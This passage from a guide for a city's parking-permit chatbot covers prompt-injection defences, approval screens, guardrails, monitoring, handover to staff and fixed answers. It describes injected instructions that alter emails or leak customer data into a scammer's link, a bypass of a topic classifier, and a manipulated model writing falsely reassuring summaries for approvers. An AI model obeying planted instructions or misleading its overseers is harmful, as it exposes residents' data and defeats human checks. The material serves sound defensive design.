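| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | It plans to look up a permit and email the details to its owner, then does so | The ability to change course because of what it finds |
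| Map-reduce: separate models each read one document and return a restricted answer | Each reads one utility bill and reports only whether the address is in the zone | Details that don't fit the restricted answer |
| Dual model: a model with tools directs another model, without tools, that reads the outside text | The second model finds an email address in a letter, and software uses it without showing it to the first | The first model's ability to react to what the letter says |
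| Code, then execute: the model writes a short program before any outside text comes in | The program finds permits that expire this month and drafts a reminder for each | Easy handling of cases the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation: software removes the user's message before the model writes the answer | The model turns a question into a search for the zone 4 fee, then writes only from the result | Answers that reflect everything else the user wrote |

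The patterns protect against different things. If the chatbot plans its steps in advance, a planted instruction can't add a new step, but it can still change the wording of an email already in the plan. Planning also doesn't protect against a manipulative message from the user, since the model reads that message before it makes the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns.

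One example is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. In the first design, a classifier rejects messages that aren't about furniture. This causes some needless refusals, and a user can get round it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated request. A security specialist used a similar method to get computer code from a comics shop's chatbot.

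The second design uses the action selector. The shop lists the requests that honest customers make, and software compares each message with the list by cosine similarity. This works like FAQ matching, but with actions instead of answers, so it can also reject a reasonable request that nobody anticipated. An attacker may still trick the software into choosing the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to carry out.

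The third design removes the customer's message before the model presents the result. A scammer may have persuaded the customer to paste in a message with hidden instructions, such as one to put the customer's data into a link to the scammer's website. Removing the message removes those instructions from the model's input. The answer may be stiffer, because the model no longer has the customer's exact wording.

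### Approval, guardrails and prompts

The city can require an employee to approve consequential actions, such as large refunds. This works only if the employee checks carefully, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, an employee who handles 200 a day will see an average of one fraudulent request a week and may get used to clicking "approve". The city should therefore require approval for only a few consequential actions. The approval screen should show the permit and payment records themselves, because a manipulated model could write a falsely reassuring summary.

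Guardrails and training come next in priority, because attackers have repeatedly got past them by changing their wording, and neither is certain to stop an attack. They are still worth having against careless abuse and accidental bad answers, as long as the city also counts how often the chatbot wrongly refuses a question.

The wording of the system prompt is the lowest priority. In the plugin study by Kaya and colleagues, strict prompts kept chatbots from doing unrelated tasks but did little to protect their tools. An instruction such as "never show another resident's data" does no harm, but the system should be safe without it.

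### Checking the chatbot after launch

Residents will ask questions that nobody anticipated, so the city needs to keep checking answers after the launch. Suppose staff check 100 random answers a week and investigate whenever ten or more are wrong. If the chatbot is 95% accurate, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If accuracy falls to 85%, staff will investigate in about 94% of weeks, so they will probably notice the drop within a week or two.

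The random sample should include conversations in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Software can also submit the 60 high-harm questions to the chatbot every night and alert staff if a fee or deadline in an answer differs from the official one.

The city should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the documents. The total score isn't enough to judge a new model. If the old model got 376 of 400 questions right and the new one gets 380, the new model may have fixed 18 answers and broken 14. If one of those 14 is about towing, the city shouldn't switch yet. Keeping the old version available lets the city switch back if problems appear later.

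The test can go out of date when the documents change. If the fee for a resident's permit rises from $40 to $45, a chatbot that gives the correct new fee will fail until staff update the expected answer. This is another reason to record the page each expected answer comes from, since staff can then find every affected question when a page changes.

Outsiders need one way to report security flaws and another to report mistakes in answers. The first should include rules on what they may test, a promise not to punish people who follow those rules, and a named employee who must reply within a few days. The city can send a test report every few months to check that somebody reads incoming reports, which would have exposed Eurostar's broken reporting process. The second should be a simple link under each answer that sends reports to someone who can correct the guidance.

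### Handing people over to staff

Some users need to speak to a person even if the chatbot works well. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, people asked for an adviser who could see their personal information. The Government Digital Service plans to connect users to the right department's staff in the same window.

TIGTA found that people who chose the wrong menu options in the US tax agency's chatbot couldn't prove their identity when it handed them over to an employee, so they couldn't discuss their own accounts. In March 2025 the agency began testing a way to log in during the chat, but managers worried that employees would have to wait 15 to 20 minutes while a taxpayer created an online account. The chatbot now tells people beforehand that they need an online account.

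The agency's records show that the number of people who gave up before reaching an employee rose from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024. The records have many errors and the 2023 figure leaves out January, but a missing month can't explain a threefold rise. Employees couldn't record why they sent someone to the telephone line, so the agency couldn't tell which problems the chat had failed to solve. The chatbot's satisfaction survey went only to people who hadn't moved on to live chat, so it left out many of those the chatbot had failed to help.

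The parking-permit chatbot should ask residents to log in before they join the queue, and should pass the conversation to staff so residents don't have to repeat themselves. The city also needs enough staff to take these handovers. If the chatbot can't help in 12% of 3,000 weekly conversations, and 60% of those residents want a person, staff will get 216 handovers a week. At ten minutes each, that is 36 hours of work, or about one full-time employee.

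### Would fixed answers be better?

The city could instead use a chatbot that gives only answers its staff have written. Staff can check every possible answer before launch, nobody can get it to invent a discount, and it doesn't depend on a model provider. But it may fail to recognise the question, as the US tax agency's chatbot often did.

Writing the answers also gets harder as the rules multiply. Four kinds of permit, six zones, three kinds of applicant and two kinds of vehicle give 144 combinations. Two more conditions with three options each would raise that to 1,296. Staff don't need a separate answer for each combination if software fills in the fee from a table, but exceptions that depend on several conditions still need their own text. For a service like GOV.UK, with tens of thousands of pages, staff couldn't write and maintain all the answers.

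The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a language model gives about 79 right answers and 9 wrong ones per 100 questions, in line with the GOV.UK Chat pilots. An invented fixed-answer chatbot answers 60 of the 100 and gets 97% of those right, which makes about 58 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and no answer is worth 0, the language model is better when

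$$79.2-8.8c>58.2-1.8c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c<3.$$

By this reckoning, the language model is the better choice for opening hours, and fixed answers are better for towing and appeal deadlines.

An operator can also have a language model interpret the question and choose from answers that staff have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design for a chatbot about medicines, which shows users only passages from the official leaflet. This prevents the model from showing users text it made up, but it may still pick the wrong passage or leave out a warning.

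This combination would suit the parking-permit chatbot well, because its subject is small enough for staff to write the answers and a language model would handle misspellings and varied wording much better than keyword matching. If no single answer is a clear match, the model can show the two most likely questions and let the resident choose. Residents whose situation fits none of the stored answers would still need a member of staff.
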